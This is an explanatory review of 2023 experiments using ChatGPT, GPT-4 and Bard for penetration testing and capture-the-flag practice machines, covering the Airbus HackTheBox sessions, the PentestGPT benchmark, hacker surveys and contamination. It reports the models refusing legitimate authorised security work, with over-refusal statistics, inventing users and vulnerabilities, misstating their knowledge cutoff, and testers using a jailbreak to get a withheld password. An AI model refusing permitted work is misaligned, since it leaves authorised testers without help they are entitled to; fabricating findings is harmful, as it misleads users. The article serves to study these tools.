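# ChatGPT and GPT-4 in penetration testing and capture-the-flag challenges: the first experiments of 2023

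## Penetration tests, capture-the-flag challenges and the chatbots of 2023

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Organisations hire specialists to run these tests so that they can fix the weaknesses before criminals exploit them. The work is slow and mostly manual, too few people can do it, and programmers have been trying for years to automate parts of it. In 2023 testers and researchers tried describing a target to ChatGPT, GPT-4 or a rival chatbot and asking what to do next. Some worked on deliberately vulnerable practice computers. Others used capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), security puzzles that a player solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag, from a vulnerable program, file or machine.

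### The phases of a test

*PENTESTGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced a testing assistant of that name, divides a standard penetration test into reconnaissance, scanning, vulnerability assessment, exploitation and post-exploitation.

Suppose a town library asks a tester to examine the server behind its room-booking page. During reconnaissance, the tester reads public information such as the library's web pages, the names of its staff, and a job advert that mentions the software in use. During scanning, the tester sends harmless requests to the server to learn which of its ports (numbered channels on which programs accept connections) respond. Two ports respond, one used by the web server and the other by an old, forgotten file-transfer service. In the vulnerability assessment, the tester works out which of these might be weak and finds that the file service lets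 visitors in without a password. Exploitation is the break-in. The tester connects to the file service, finds a password in a backup of the booking page's settings, and uses it to log in to the server as an ordinary user. Post-exploitation covers whatever an intruder could do from there. The next aim is usually privilege escalation, the move from an ordinary account to administrator (or "root") control of the machine, and after that perhaps a move to other machines on the network. Finally, the tester writes the report and the library shuts down the file service.

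The tester in this story had to recognize that a file found in one place gave access to another, and remember the file when the login came up, but didn't have to write brilliant code.

Real penetration tests do not follow the phases in order. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that goes broad first and then deep, with the tester constantly deciding which path to follow and when to give one up. For *Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023), twelve professional testers described their assignments. Two of them said that on internal networks they often find the top administrator's credentials in the first phase, make a note and carry on with other attacks until the agreed time runs out. A penetration test typically takes one or two people five to ten days. Only "red team" assignments, in which three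 or four people covertly pursue a set goal, run to thirty days or more.

### Practice machines and puzzles

Many testers train on practice machines, which are deliberately vulnerable computers that a learner scans, breaks into and eventually controls fully. HackTheBox runs such machines in the cloud, and VulnHub offers them as downloads. Many of the machines have written solutions, called walkthroughs. Researchers have found these useful because they can divide a walkthrough into sub-tasks, such as running a port scan or exploiting one vulnerability, and score each separately, so that a model that gets only halfway still gets partial credit.

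A CTF challenge is usually smaller. In the common "jeopardy" format players face a series of separate puzzles on different topics, which Tann, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Capture-The-Flag Challenges and Certification Questions*, sort into five categories:

- Web: a website or web service with a bug through which the player gains extra privileges.
- Cryptography: a secret behind a badly applied encryption scheme, which the player has to break.
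- Forensics: digital traces, such as a copy of a computer's memory or a recording of network traffic, in which the flag lies buried.
- Reverse engineering: a program in machine code, which the player turns back into something readable to learn how it works.
- Binary exploitation: a program with a flaw that lets the player change what it does or take control of the machine it runs on.

The testers in the interview study thought well of CTFs. Skills from CTFs helped them at work and vice versa, though specialists in industrial systems found the challenges shallow. In *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) question the mix of topics in CTFs. Reverse engineering and exploit writing are mainly done by security researchers, while the people who test clients' systems mostly look for misconfigurations and known flaws, and leave forensics to others. Of the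 200 tasks in the NYU CTF dataset, Happe and Cito counted 19 in web testing. A high CTF score can therefore reflect skills that a penetration tester rarely needs.

### How a client's network differs

The biggest difference is that a practice machine is built to be broken into, so the player knows there is a way in. A client's system may have no exploitable flaw, as Deng and colleagues point out, and then "nothing found" is the correct result. Their PentestGPT benchmark gave no credit for that result because it included no harmless targets, which would have exposed false alarms.

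Practice machines can have more than one attack path, although the 2026 paper describes CTF challenges as having only one. Happe and Cito note that teaching machines typically contain several flaws, and that on one such machine the models kept taking the same easy route. Hard machines can also contain decoy services that look vulnerable but are not, which testers call rabbit holes.

A live network also changes during a test. Happe and Cito note that clean test cases tend to leave out chains of dependent steps across several machines, exploits that work only sometimes and may crash the target, users and scheduled jobs that come and go, and defenders who react. Internal network tests run on systems in daily use. In a power plant, a crash could be catastrophic, so testers coordinate closely with the client and often wait for a scheduled shutdown.

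In other respects, a client makes the job easier. It may give the tester accounts, describe its software or switch off a firewall to save paid hours. When only a single application is being tested, the client commonly supplies a separate copy that the tester is free to break. Success on a practice machine is therefore good evidence of technical skill but weak evidence of the caution and judgement needed on a live system.

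### What scanners and scripts leave to people

Penetration testers already used automated tools in 2023. Vulnerability scanners compare the software on a target with databases of known faults. Enumeration scripts collect the settings of a machine that the tester has already entered and mark possible openings. Both follow fixed rules, and *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023) describes how small differences in a system's setup can defeat them. A script with hard-coded locations can miss a program installed in an unusual folder or a service running on an unusual port. The script also cannot use what it finds. If a stored email contains a password, a person has to read the email and think of trying the password.

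Exploitation on Linux systems has also remained mostly manual, partly for safety. Metasploit, a widely used collection of attack tools, dropped its automatic exploitation module in 2011, in part because the module damaged systems in its default mode.

The testers Happe and Cito interviewed were content with tools for narrow jobs. Tools were good at finding injection flaws, where an attacker enters commands into an input field. In web tests, the testers spent most of their effort on authorisation, which determines whether a given user may see a given record. This is hard to automate because the answer depends on what the application is for. Several remarked that a "fully automated tool cannot replace a pen-tester".

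Happe and Cito (2023), in *Getting pwn'd by AI*, concluded from the interviews that testers need human "sparring partners", colleagues a stuck tester can ask for other ideas or approaches, and asked whether a language model could fill the role. The interview study itself uses the phrase "human checklist". A typical job has only one or two people, so such a colleague is not always available. The role is also less demanding for a chatbot than full automation, because a sparring partner can be wrong quite often and still be worth asking, as long as somebody else decides what to do.

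### The chatbots and their limits

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, built on a model from its GPT-3.5 series (OpenAI, 2022). GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023 (Willison, 2023). ChatGPT users had to pay for access to GPT-4, $20 a month according to The Decoder, so "ChatGPT" in a paper from that year may mean either model. Tann and colleagues, for example, list the GPT-3.5 version. They date Google's Bard to 21 March 2023 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a newer OpenAI model, to 4 May. They name PaLM 2 as the model behind Bard, whereas Deng and colleagues name LaMDA, so the two groups may well have tested different models under the same brand.

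These systems read and write text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement, the standard version had a window of 8,192 tokens, and a limited group of customers got one with 32,768, or about 50 pages. The Decoder estimates that 8,000 tokens are equivalent to 4,000 to 6,000 words. The GPT-3.5 model in *Getting pwn'd by AI* had a window of about 4,000 tokens, or 2,000 to 3,000 words at the same rate.

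GPT-4's token limit in the PentestGPT study is uncertain. Deng and colleagues give it as 32k where they list their models and 8,000 where they explain GPT-4's failures.

A long scan result could fill much of such a window. Once a session outgrows the window, earlier text has to be dropped, which in the library example might include the forgotten password. Testers experienced this as context loss, the model's failure to use earlier findings as a session grows longer. Deng and colleagues list small windows among the limits of 2023 that newer models, which can hold a million tokens, have largely removed.

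OpenAI warned at launch that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Invented output presented as fact is usually called hallucination. In a penetration test, a model may invent a tool option or a user account, and Deng and colleagues saw models make up whole tools. These mistakes waste fairly little time because the command fails at once, but an invented vulnerability can take up a tester's afternoon.

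Contamination, the presence of a test's solution in the model's training data, is harder to notice. Walkthroughs of practice machines are public, so a model may have been trained on them. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included a minority of the exam problems it used to demonstrate the model's abilities. Most of that data ended in September 2021, so a machine from 2022 is a fairer test than an older one.

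A model can legitimately learn a technique from a walkthrough, as human testers do, but a test is unreliable if the model recalls the answer to that particular machine. Happe and Cito recommend changing usernames, passwords and file paths for each run, which would make much of a memorised answer useless. They also recommend planting "canaries", marker strings that help to show later whether a test has leaked into training data. Their worry has proved justified, since *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists a recent CTF benchmark, CTFusion, whose makers detected 71 cases of memorisation and a 29% drop in success after removing them.

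### Three working arrangements

The chatbots of 2023 produced text but could not run commands themselves, so a person or a program had to act on what they wrote. The studies arranged this in three ways, and the choice affects what their results can show.

In the loosest arrangement, the model serves as a sparring partner. The tester asks it for ideas and decides what to do with them. This is closest to how a professional would use a chatbot. Such a test can show whether the advice is useful, but not how much the model contributed to a success, because an experienced tester discards bad suggestions that a beginner may follow. The result may also change when another person repeats the test.

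A human relay carries out the model's instructions and reports the results without adding advice, to try to keep the tester's own judgement out of the experiment. Deng and colleagues used certified testers as relays and told them to execute each command unaltered, even when they saw that it was wrong. This setup can test whether a model is able to plan a whole break-in and knows the tools for it.

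The testers still contributed some skill of their own, which probably helped the models a little. They used their expertise to operate graphical programs, described images in words, and corrected commands meant for a different version of a tool. However, the researchers put the models at a disadvantage by forbidding general vulnerability scanners, which a working tester would normally use, because they wanted to measure the model and not the scanner.

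In a command loop, a program runs the model's commands on a test machine and returns the output to the model, with no person in between. Happe and Cito built an early one in 2023. Researchers can see what the model does without help, including whether it recovers from its own errors, and can run the loop dozens of times to measure how much the results vary. The loop also keeps a full record of commands and output, so researchers can check whether a suggestion was based on something the model had found or only on patterns from its training.

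A score from a loop, though, reflects the model together with its scaffold (the prompts, memory and tools around it). If the program passes on too little of the earlier output, the model may fail because it lacks information that a human relay's chat session would still have contained. Scores from loops and relays are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model on the same machine.

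## What testers reported after working with ChatGPT

Some of the first accounts came from testers who used ChatGPT as a practice partner. The most detailed is *Capture the Flag with ChatGPT* (2024), by Casey and Chamberlain of the aircraft maker Airbus. In early 2023, they worked through four HackTheBox practice machines with ChatGPT, which was then based on GPT-3.5.

### Four machines at Airbus

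Casey and Chamberlain picked four Linux machines with high user ratings to give ChatGPT a better chance. Most were still active, so no walkthroughs existed online and ChatGPT was unlikely to have memorised the solutions. Each machine had a separate chat session that opened with the same message, in which the user introduced himself as a security researcher in a CTF who wanted advice on where to look next.

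| Machine | Difficulty | Way in | Way to root |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTwo | Easy | Database flaw in a WordPress booking plugin, then a flaw that exposes files containing a login | Root password in a password manager with a crackable key |
| Precious | Easy | Command injection in a page that turns web addresses into PDFs | Unsafe data handling in a maintenance script |
| Soccer | Easy | Default administrator password, then a database flaw that reveals a user's login | Weakness in a program that runs commands as another user |
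| BroScience | Medium | Flaw that exposes the website's source code, then unsafe data handling and cracked passwords | Command injection in a script that checks certificates |

Most of the findings concern two machines, MetaTwo and BroScience. Soccer appears only in a passage on invented vulnerabilities, and Precious does not appear at all. Casey and Chamberlain report nothing about ChatGPT's help with privilege escalation on any machine, and they give no success rate, although they had planned to measure one.

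ChatGPT's first advice was vague when the testers gave it little detail. On BroScience, a port scan had found a website, and the testers told ChatGPT little more than that it had a login form and ran on PHP, a common language for web programs. ChatGPT replied with a list of steps that most professionals take without thinking. On MetaTwo, the testers named the services on the machine and got a better answer. Because the site ran on WordPress, a system for managing websites, ChatGPT suggested WPScan, a scanner built for WordPress, and gave the exact command for listing users, plugins and themes. It also recommended running the port scanner Nmap, although the testers had already pasted in Nmap's output.

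Finding the right attack took longer. ChatGPT first suggested that BroScience's login form might be open to password guessing or to SQL injection, an attack on the site's database. Neither worked. The general web scanners it recommended found hidden directories and helped the testers discover a missing part of a web address. After "a lot of back and forth", ChatGPT named the right class of attack, directory traversal, which lets a visitor read files outside the folder a website is meant to show. It explained how the attack works and how to tell whether a site is vulnerable. To get past a detection system, ChatGPT correctly suggested encoding the request differently, but it didn't give enough detail for the testers to do so from the answer alone. Casey and Chamberlain call its overall performance on this task moderately good.

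ChatGPT did better when it had text to read. It picked out an outdated version of WordPress, an outdated theme and two user accounts from WPScan's output on MetaTwo, and advised looking up known vulnerabilities in the old software. The testers considered that its most useful suggestion. The paper does not list the outdated booking plugin, which was the way in, among the things ChatGPT noticed, and it does not identify who spotted the plugin.

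ChatGPT was also good at explaining code. The testers gave it PHP files from BroScience, and it described the logic and the purpose of each function. They also praised it for untangling obfuscated scripts, which are deliberately made hard to read, and called it their preferred tool for PowerShell scripts. They gave no example or comparison for either claim. PowerShell is mainly a Windows language and all four machines ran Linux, so their opinion about PowerShell may well come from other work.

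### The user who was not there

The most instructive failure came on MetaTwo, where the testers had used the plugin flaw to read the machine's list of user accounts. The list was encoded in Base64, which represents any data using 64 ordinary characters.

Base64 takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time, splits them into four groups of six bits and looks up each group in a fixed table. The letters "roo", for example, are the bytes 01110010, 01101111 and 01101111. Regrouped, these become 011100, 100110, 111101 and 101111, or 28, 38, 61 and 47, which the table converts to "cm9v". Decoding uses the same table in reverse. It has exactly one right answer, which a standard command produces instantly.

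ChatGPT's decoded list left out the user "jnelson", who was important for solving the machine. Casey and Chamberlain noticed because they also decoded the text on the command line and compared the results. ChatGPT at first replied that the encoded text contained no such user. When they asked it to decode the text again, it included the account, but with the full name "John Nelson", which appears nowhere in the original. The testers had already mentioned the username by then, so ChatGPT may have taken the username from their question rather than from the encoded text.

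To check, they told ChatGPT that yet another user was missing. ChatGPT added "jsmith", who did not exist.

This is the closest thing to a controlled test in the paper, because the testers knew the right answer and deliberately made a false claim. A language model produces text that fits a pattern, and lists of Linux accounts follow a very regular one, so an invented line looks just like a real one. Casey and Chamberlain advise testers to use an ordinary decoding tool.

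### Invented vulnerabilities

Testers use a publicly known vulnerability's catalogue number, called a CVE number, to look up what the flaw does and which versions it affects. After ChatGPT's update of 9 February 2023, the testers asked it about the CVE number for MetaTwo's plugin flaw, which dated from 2022. ChatGPT instead described a flaw in Microsoft Office, SharePoint and Visual Studio that lets an attacker run programs remotely. It cited the catalogue's real page for the number they had asked about, which described the WordPress plugin.

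ChatGPT also supplied a link to an article on how to use the exploit, but the link was dead and the testers found no trace of the article in the Internet Archive. On the Soccer machine, ChatGPT usefully suggested trying default administrator passwords. When the testers asked about the flaw in its file manager, however, ChatGPT pointed to a flaw in a different file-sharing product. It also got that flaw's severity score wrong, giving 8.8 instead of 9.8.

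When the testers repeated the MetaTwo question after the update of 23 March 2023, ChatGPT answered that its information ended in September 2021. This was an improvement, since a tester who reads "I don't know" looks up the answer. ChatGPT's description of its own knowledge was still unreliable. It named Log4Shell as the latest vulnerability it knew, but Log4Shell became public in December 2021, three months after the stated cutoff.

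### Reconnaissance from memory

*Maximizing Penetration Testing Success with Effective Reconnaissance Techniques using ChatGPT* (Temara, 2023) is much more enthusiastic. Temara asked ChatGPT about a target organisation, including its internet addresses, domain names, suppliers, encryption settings and network protocols, and got detailed answers to every question. Temara concludes that ChatGPT makes reconnaissance much more efficient because it combines the work of several tools.

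However, Temara does not report checking the answers against the real systems. Some of the answers would fit almost any large organisation. ChatGPT listed protocols for web pages, email and looking up domain names, which nearly every company uses. The encryption versions it might return range from the obsolete SSL 3.0 to the current TLS 1.3. A tester needs to know which of these a particular server still accepts, and a scanner can find that out in seconds by querying the server. Given Casey and Chamberlain's experience with invented users and vulnerabilities, a plausible list is weak evidence that ChatGPT had any real information about the target.

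OpenAI's own experts were less impressed with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report released with the model in March 2023, states that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for reconnaissance, exploiting vulnerabilities or moving around a network. In social engineering (tricking people rather than machines), it struggled with factual tasks such as listing targets, but it could draft realistic phishing emails when the user supplied background knowledge.

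### What OpenAI's experts found

From August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts in fields from chemistry to law to look for risks in GPT-4. It contracted some of them, but does not say how many, to test whether the model could help find, assess and exploit software vulnerabilities. They found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough for its context window, but performed poorly at building working exploits for them. OpenAI names hallucination and the limited context window as the main obstacles, and considers the model less effective than existing tools at complex tasks such as finding new vulnerabilities.

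In one published example, GPT-4 reads a piece of code and lists five weaknesses, including an outdated method of protecting passwords, an SQL injection vulnerability and a secret key written into the program. OpenAI acknowledges that it hand-picked the examples in the document, so this one shows what the model could do, but not how often.

Like the testers at Airbus, OpenAI's testers found the models good at explaining code and weaker at turning an explanation into a working attack. The agreement is more convincing because the two groups tested different models, GPT-3.5 at Airbus and early versions of GPT-4 at OpenAI. However, OpenAI paid for its tests and was about to sell the product, and it published only a summary without tasks or scores.

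### Reports, scripts and second opinions

In *Generative AI for pentesting*, Hilario, Azam and colleagues (2024) used the ChatGPT 3.5 release of 24 May 2023 in all five phases of a penetration test on a VulnHub machine. They found the speed of its responses "amazing" and concluded that it can supply the commands for a complete test and write an accurate report that misses no key finding. The machine was publicly available, so contamination is a greater worry than with the active machines at Airbus. Hilario and colleagues also warned against relying too heavily on such tools, because a person still has to confirm the vulnerabilities and catch those the model overlooked.

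Working testers often describe more modest uses. Six spoke to the toolmaker Pentest-Tools.com for its blog article *Offensive security pros share how ChatGPT impacts their work*, published around the start of 2024. Matei Anthony Josephs of KPMG valued ChatGPT mainly for writing reports, especially executive summaries. Alexandru Piriu of Dploit used it to summarise confusing source code, but warned colleagues that pasting in too much of a client's code could break a confidentiality agreement. Darius Moldovan of Bit Sentinel had it write scripts that check a large network for a particular vulnerable service.

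Madalin Dogaru of ThreatConnect came closest to using ChatGPT as the sparring partner that Happe and Cito had in mind. Before a covert assignment, he asked it to criticize his plan, which he changed if he agreed with the criticism. He also had it review the code of his own tools, measured the effect of its suggestions, and reported speed gains of up to 40% over a weekend's work. This is one of the few quantified claims in the article, and it concerns programming rather than breaking into systems.

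### Refusals

At Airbus, ChatGPT's refusals hindered legitimate work. When Casey and Chamberlain asked for known exploits for MetaTwo's outdated plugin, ChatGPT declined, citing OpenAI's usage policy, so they found one online. Later, it decoded some data from the same machine but removed the database password and left out the login for the file-transfer service, which they needed for the next stage. They tried rephrasing the request, but ChatGPT showed the password only after they used a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat a model's restrictions.

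The testers attributed the missing details to a filter for sensitive information. That explains the missing password, but not the missing character-set settings for the database, which are not sensitive. Some of the gaps may have come from ordinary decoding errors like the one that lost "jnelson".

Others had similar trouble. Temara reports that ChatGPT rejected some requests and later gave invalid answers to questions that had once worked. Moldovan found that restrictions on certain words made exploit work harder. Vuk Markovic, a tester at cadooz, recalled that earlier versions had written exploit code readily and found the newer one "not very helpful". OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests, but an authorised tester and a criminal can type the same question, and a chatbot cannot check which of them has permission.

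None of these reports includes a count of refusals. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) later counted them in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, using 2,390 requests from a US contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which the students stated their authorisation or mentioned the contest, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Part of that gap could reflect riskier tasks, but when the researchers removed the statements from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. The Airbus sessions all began with such a statement, but nobody tested whether it made the ChatGPT of early 2023 more or less likely to refuse.

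In *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for penetration testing, models refused far less often, in 6 of the 648 runs (0.93%) that asked for an exploit. This is partly because *PentestEval* counted only cases in which a model clearly did not attempt the task, while Campbell and colleagues also counted vague answers that avoided usable detail. The requests also differed, since the students wrote theirs during an attack and the benchmark used prepared ones. How often a tester is refused therefore depends heavily on the model and on how the request is presented.

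Providers have since begun to check who is asking. In 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models could still refuse to help with authorised penetration testing. Its Daybreak programme now offers models that refuse less to security teams that pass a review. Advanced authorised testing requires the programme's "Red" tier, which is open only to organisations. The two Airbus testers could probably have qualified through their employer, but a freelance tester can apply only for the lower tier.

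### How many hackers used it

In 2023, two companies that run bug bounty platforms surveyed larger groups, made up of their own users. Organisations use these platforms to pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities.

Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker 2023* (2023) draws on 1,000 responses, from 85 countries according to Security Magazine's *Hackers* (2023). Among respondents, 64% already used generative AI in their hacking, 30% planned to, and 6% neither used it nor planned to. The most common uses were automating tasks (50%) and analysing data (48%), ahead of identifying vulnerabilities (36%), validating findings (35%) and reconnaissance (33%). Hackers also told Bugcrowd that they used chatbots to translate and to draft reports, which matters on a platform where most users come from non-English-speaking countries.

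The report's headline figure of 94% who "plan to start using AI" includes the 64% who had already started; only 30% had plans to. Bugcrowd also writes that 78% expect AI to disrupt their work within five years, but that figure includes people who chose "in 5+ years". The text gives a figure of 91% on whether AI increases the value of hacking, but the chart for that question repeats the numbers from the chart beside it, on whether AI outperforms hackers, so it doesn't support the 91%.

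HackerOne (2023) gathered the views of more than 2,000 hackers and published the results in October. Its summary said that 61% "will use and develop" hacking tools based on generative AI to find more vulnerabilities, but ITPro's *Two-thirds of ethical hackers using generative AI in bug hunting* described these tools as already in use. HackerOne also reported that 66% intended to use generative AI to write better reports, 53% to write code and 33% to overcome language barriers. It compiled the report between June 2022 and September 2023, starting five months before ChatGPT was released.

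Both companies earn money from human hackers' work, and Bugcrowd's finding that 72% of hackers doubt AI will ever match their creativity is in line with that commercial interest. OpenAI was also a Bugcrowd customer, with a bounty programme that began in April 2023, and was featured in the same report. The respondents also differed from the professionals in the interview study. Of Bugcrowd's respondents, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and only 29% hacked full time.

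The surveys are still decent evidence that generative AI spread quickly among bug hunters, and it has spread further since. In a later McKinsey interview, *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague says nearly 90% of HackerOne's researchers use the most advanced models. The 2023 figures measure how many people used the chatbots or meant to, not how many vulnerabilities they found with them.

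### How much was the tester's skill

Nobody at Airbus attacked the same four machines without ChatGPT, so the testers could not tell whether it made them faster or slower. HackTheBox rates three of the machines as easy, and a professional with a search engine might have been just as fast.

Casey and Chamberlain also don't count their questions or ChatGPT's wrong suggestions. The "back and forth" on BroScience could mean five messages or fifty. Without a count, readers can't tell whether ChatGPT was right half the time or only once in twenty attempts, with an expert waiting for the good answer. The testers also describe only one conversation per machine, although chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. OpenAI updated ChatGPT during the study, so the testers could not have repeated the February sessions in April.

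The testers' own skill is the hardest factor to separate from ChatGPT's contribution. They abandoned the attacks on BroScience's login form, found the plugin exploit that ChatGPT would not name, and opened the catalogue page that showed ChatGPT had invented a vulnerability. They wanted to know whether a user needs basic security knowledge to get useful answers, but the study included no beginners and so could not answer this. The paper still recommends ChatGPT particularly to inexperienced testers. A beginner who trusted ChatGPT's decoded list of accounts on MetaTwo would have missed the account "jnelson".

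## Thirteen practice machines with a person as the model's hands

The testers at Airbus chose which of ChatGPT's suggestions to follow, so their sessions could not show how far the model would have got without that help. Deng and colleagues tried to find out in an experiment published in August 2023, in which certified penetration testers did whatever GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Bard told them to do on 13 practice machines. The testers gained full control of five machines with GPT-4's instructions, two with Bard's and one with GPT-3.5's, but no model solved a hard machine.

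The researchers designed PentestGPT to address the failures they had seen in this experiment. They presented a revised version of the paper at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024.

### Machines and sub-tasks

Deng and colleagues chose seven easy, four medium and two hard machines from HackTheBox and VulnHub. Together, the machines cover every entry in the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of the main classes of web vulnerability. The researchers started from the platforms' own difficulty ratings and set the final ratings with three certified testers, some of whom co-wrote the paper.

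They then divided the machines' walkthroughs into a total of 182 sub-tasks. Each sub-task is either a step from a US government guide to security testing, such as cracking a password, or the exploitation of one type of flaw listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Because some machines have several valid solutions, the three testers also attacked the machines independently and wrote their own walkthroughs. The researchers adjusted the sub-tasks to fit these. Easy machines have an average of 11 sub-tasks each, while medium and hard ones have an average of 17 or 18.

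Every sub-task counts the same, whether it is a routine port scan or a difficult exploit. The sub-tasks also depend on one another. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), which divides similar machines into 8 to 22 sub-tasks each, calls such tasks "history-dependent" because what a model finds early affects what it can do later. A model that fails to get into a machine therefore loses credit for the steps that require access, including any it could have done easily.

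### How a trial ran

Deng and colleagues printed part of a session with GPT-4. The tester calls it a certified experiment for education and research, asks for step-by-step instructions, and gives the target's network address and operating system. GPT-4 suggests checking that the machine is online and then scanning its ports. The tester pastes in the scan results, which show a web server, a remote-login service and a file-transfer port that seems to be behind a firewall. GPT-4 comments on each, recommends starting with the web server because web servers usually offer the most to attack, and names some tools for examining it.

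A trial continued like this until the machine was solved or the session reached a deadlock. After each trial the testers restarted the machines, so that nothing from one attempt could help the next.

They tried each of the 13 machines five times with each of the three models, for a total of 195 trials. This calculation appears only in the August 2023 version. The conference version keeps the total but omits the five repetitions, which may be why Happe and Cito left PentestGPT's number of runs blank in their review of 19 papers. Among the studies that gave a number, the median was five.

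The ban on vulnerability scanners still left the models a good deal of automated help. It covered general scanners such as OpenVAS, but the testers could use tools that check for one type of flaw, such as sqlmap for SQL injection. In the printed session, GPT-4 also recommends Nikto, which checks a web server for known vulnerabilities, faulty settings and leftover default files. Deng and colleagues themselves listed Nikto as a "web server vulnerability scanner" in 2026.

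### What the models solved

The conference version gives these results:

| Model | Easy (7 machines, 77 sub-tasks) | Medium (4 machines, 71 sub-tasks) | Hard (2 machines, 34 sub-tasks) | All (13 machines, 182 sub-tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 machine, 24 sub-tasks | 0 machines, 13 sub-tasks | 0 machines, 5 sub-tasks | 1 machine, 42 sub-tasks (23%) |
| GPT-4 | 4 machines, 55 sub-tasks | 1 machine, 30 sub-tasks | 0 machines, 10 sub-tasks | 5 machines, 95 sub-tasks (52%) |
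| Bard | 2 machines, 29 sub-tasks | 0 machines, 16 sub-tasks | 0 machines, 5 sub-tasks | 2 machines, 50 sub-tasks (27%) |

GPT-4 was clearly the best of the three, although the number of machines solved would be weak evidence on its own. If GPT-4 solved every machine that Bard solved, their results differed on only three machines, and even if the two models were equally good, there would be a one in eight chance that GPT-4 was the one to solve all three. But GPT-4 also completed almost twice as many sub-tasks as Bard, which makes luck a much less likely explanation.

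GPT-3.5 solved only one of seven easy machines. The Airbus testers had found the same model family useful, which suggests that much of what they achieved came from their own judgement.

On the hard machines, all three models could start the reconnaissance but struggled to exploit what they found. One of these machines, Falafel, has an SQL injection flaw that resists sqlmap, so a tester has to build the attack by hand. Deng and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not do this without an expert's help.

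### Port scans and source code

The success rates differ widely between types of sub-task:

| Type of sub-task | Total | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port scanning | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Web enumeration (listing a site's pages and features) | 18 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Code analysis (looking for flaws in source code) | 18 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Shell construction (writing code that gives command-line access) | 11 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
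| File enumeration (searching files for useful information) | 11 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Command injection | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

All three models did equally well at port scanning, which requires running one standard tool and reading its output. Port scans made up 9 of the 42 sub-tasks that GPT-3.5 completed. GPT-4's lead came from other sub-tasks, especially searching files and writing code to gain access to the target.

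Deng and colleagues name code analysis among the models' strengths and say that GPT-4 interprets code better than the others, but their figures don't support either claim very well. GPT-4 completed 5 of 18 code-analysis sub-tasks (28%), far below its overall rate of 52%, and the other models completed 4 each. The testers at Airbus and OpenAI had also praised the models' handling of code, but mostly for explaining what it does. In this benchmark, a model had to find a weakness in the code that would help it break in.

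Some of the difference in results between port scanning and code analysis may come from when they occur in an attack. A test starts with port scanning, so every model gets to try it. Source code often becomes available only after an earlier step has worked, so a model may have failed some code analysis sub-tasks without ever seeing the code.

### What best-of-five scoring hides

Deng and colleagues counted a machine as solved if at least one of the five attempts succeeded. This scoring can make an unreliable model look fairly dependable. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts therefore has a 67% chance of getting credit for the machine. With a 10% success rate the chance is 41%, and with a 50% success rate it is 97%.

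Without the number of successes per machine, the published scores give only a range for each model's success rate per attempt. GPT-4 solved five machines in 65 attempts, so between 5 and 25 attempts succeeded, or 8% to 38%. The range is 3% to 15% for Bard and 2% to 8% for GPT-3.5.

Taking the best of five attempts is still a reasonable way to measure what a patient user could eventually achieve on a practice machine. Deng and colleagues defend the same rule in their later tests of PentestGPT, noting that testers and CTF players may try repeatedly. But on a client's network, a failed attempt may crash a system or alert the defenders.

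The rule also applied to each sub-task separately. Suppose one attempt on the library server from the earlier example examines only the file service, and another examines only the booking page. The model gets credit for both sets of findings, although it never had them together in one session. GPT-4's 95 sub-tasks may therefore represent more progress than it made in any single set of attempts. Pooling findings from five sessions also hides some of the effect of context loss.

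### Why the attempts failed

The researchers went through the trials by hand and sorted the main causes of failure:

| Cause | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context loss | 25 | 18 | 31 | 74 |
| Wrong commands | 23 | 12 | 20 | 55 |
| Deadlock | 19 | 10 | 16 | 45 |
| Misread scan results | 13 | 9 | 18 | 40 |
| Misread source code | 16 | 11 | 10 | 37 |
| No working exploit | 11 | 15 | 8 | 34 |
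| All listed causes | 107 | 75 | 103 | 285 |

The causes add up to 285, but there were only 195 trials, so some trials must have had more than one. The paper doesn't give the number of failed trials, but the machine scores show that it was between 155 and 187. The models solved eight of the 39 combinations of model and machine, so at least eight trials succeeded and at most 187 failed. All five trials failed for each of the other 31 combinations, which makes at least 155 failures. Context loss accounts for only 26% of the listed causes, but if the researchers recorded it no more than once per trial, it affected between 40% and 48% of the failed trials.

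For GPT-4, the second most common cause of failure was the lack of a working exploit, with 15 cases, ahead of wrong commands with 12. It had more such cases than either of the weaker models, probably because it more often got far enough to need an exploit. A model that misreads the first scan never reaches that point. OpenAI's experts had also noticed GPT-4's weakness with exploits.

When the models gave wrong commands, they had often picked a suitable tool but got its settings wrong. "Deadlock" is a less informative label because it describes how a trial ended, not why. A model that loses track of an earlier finding may well end up in a deadlock, so the researchers could have recorded one problem as two causes.

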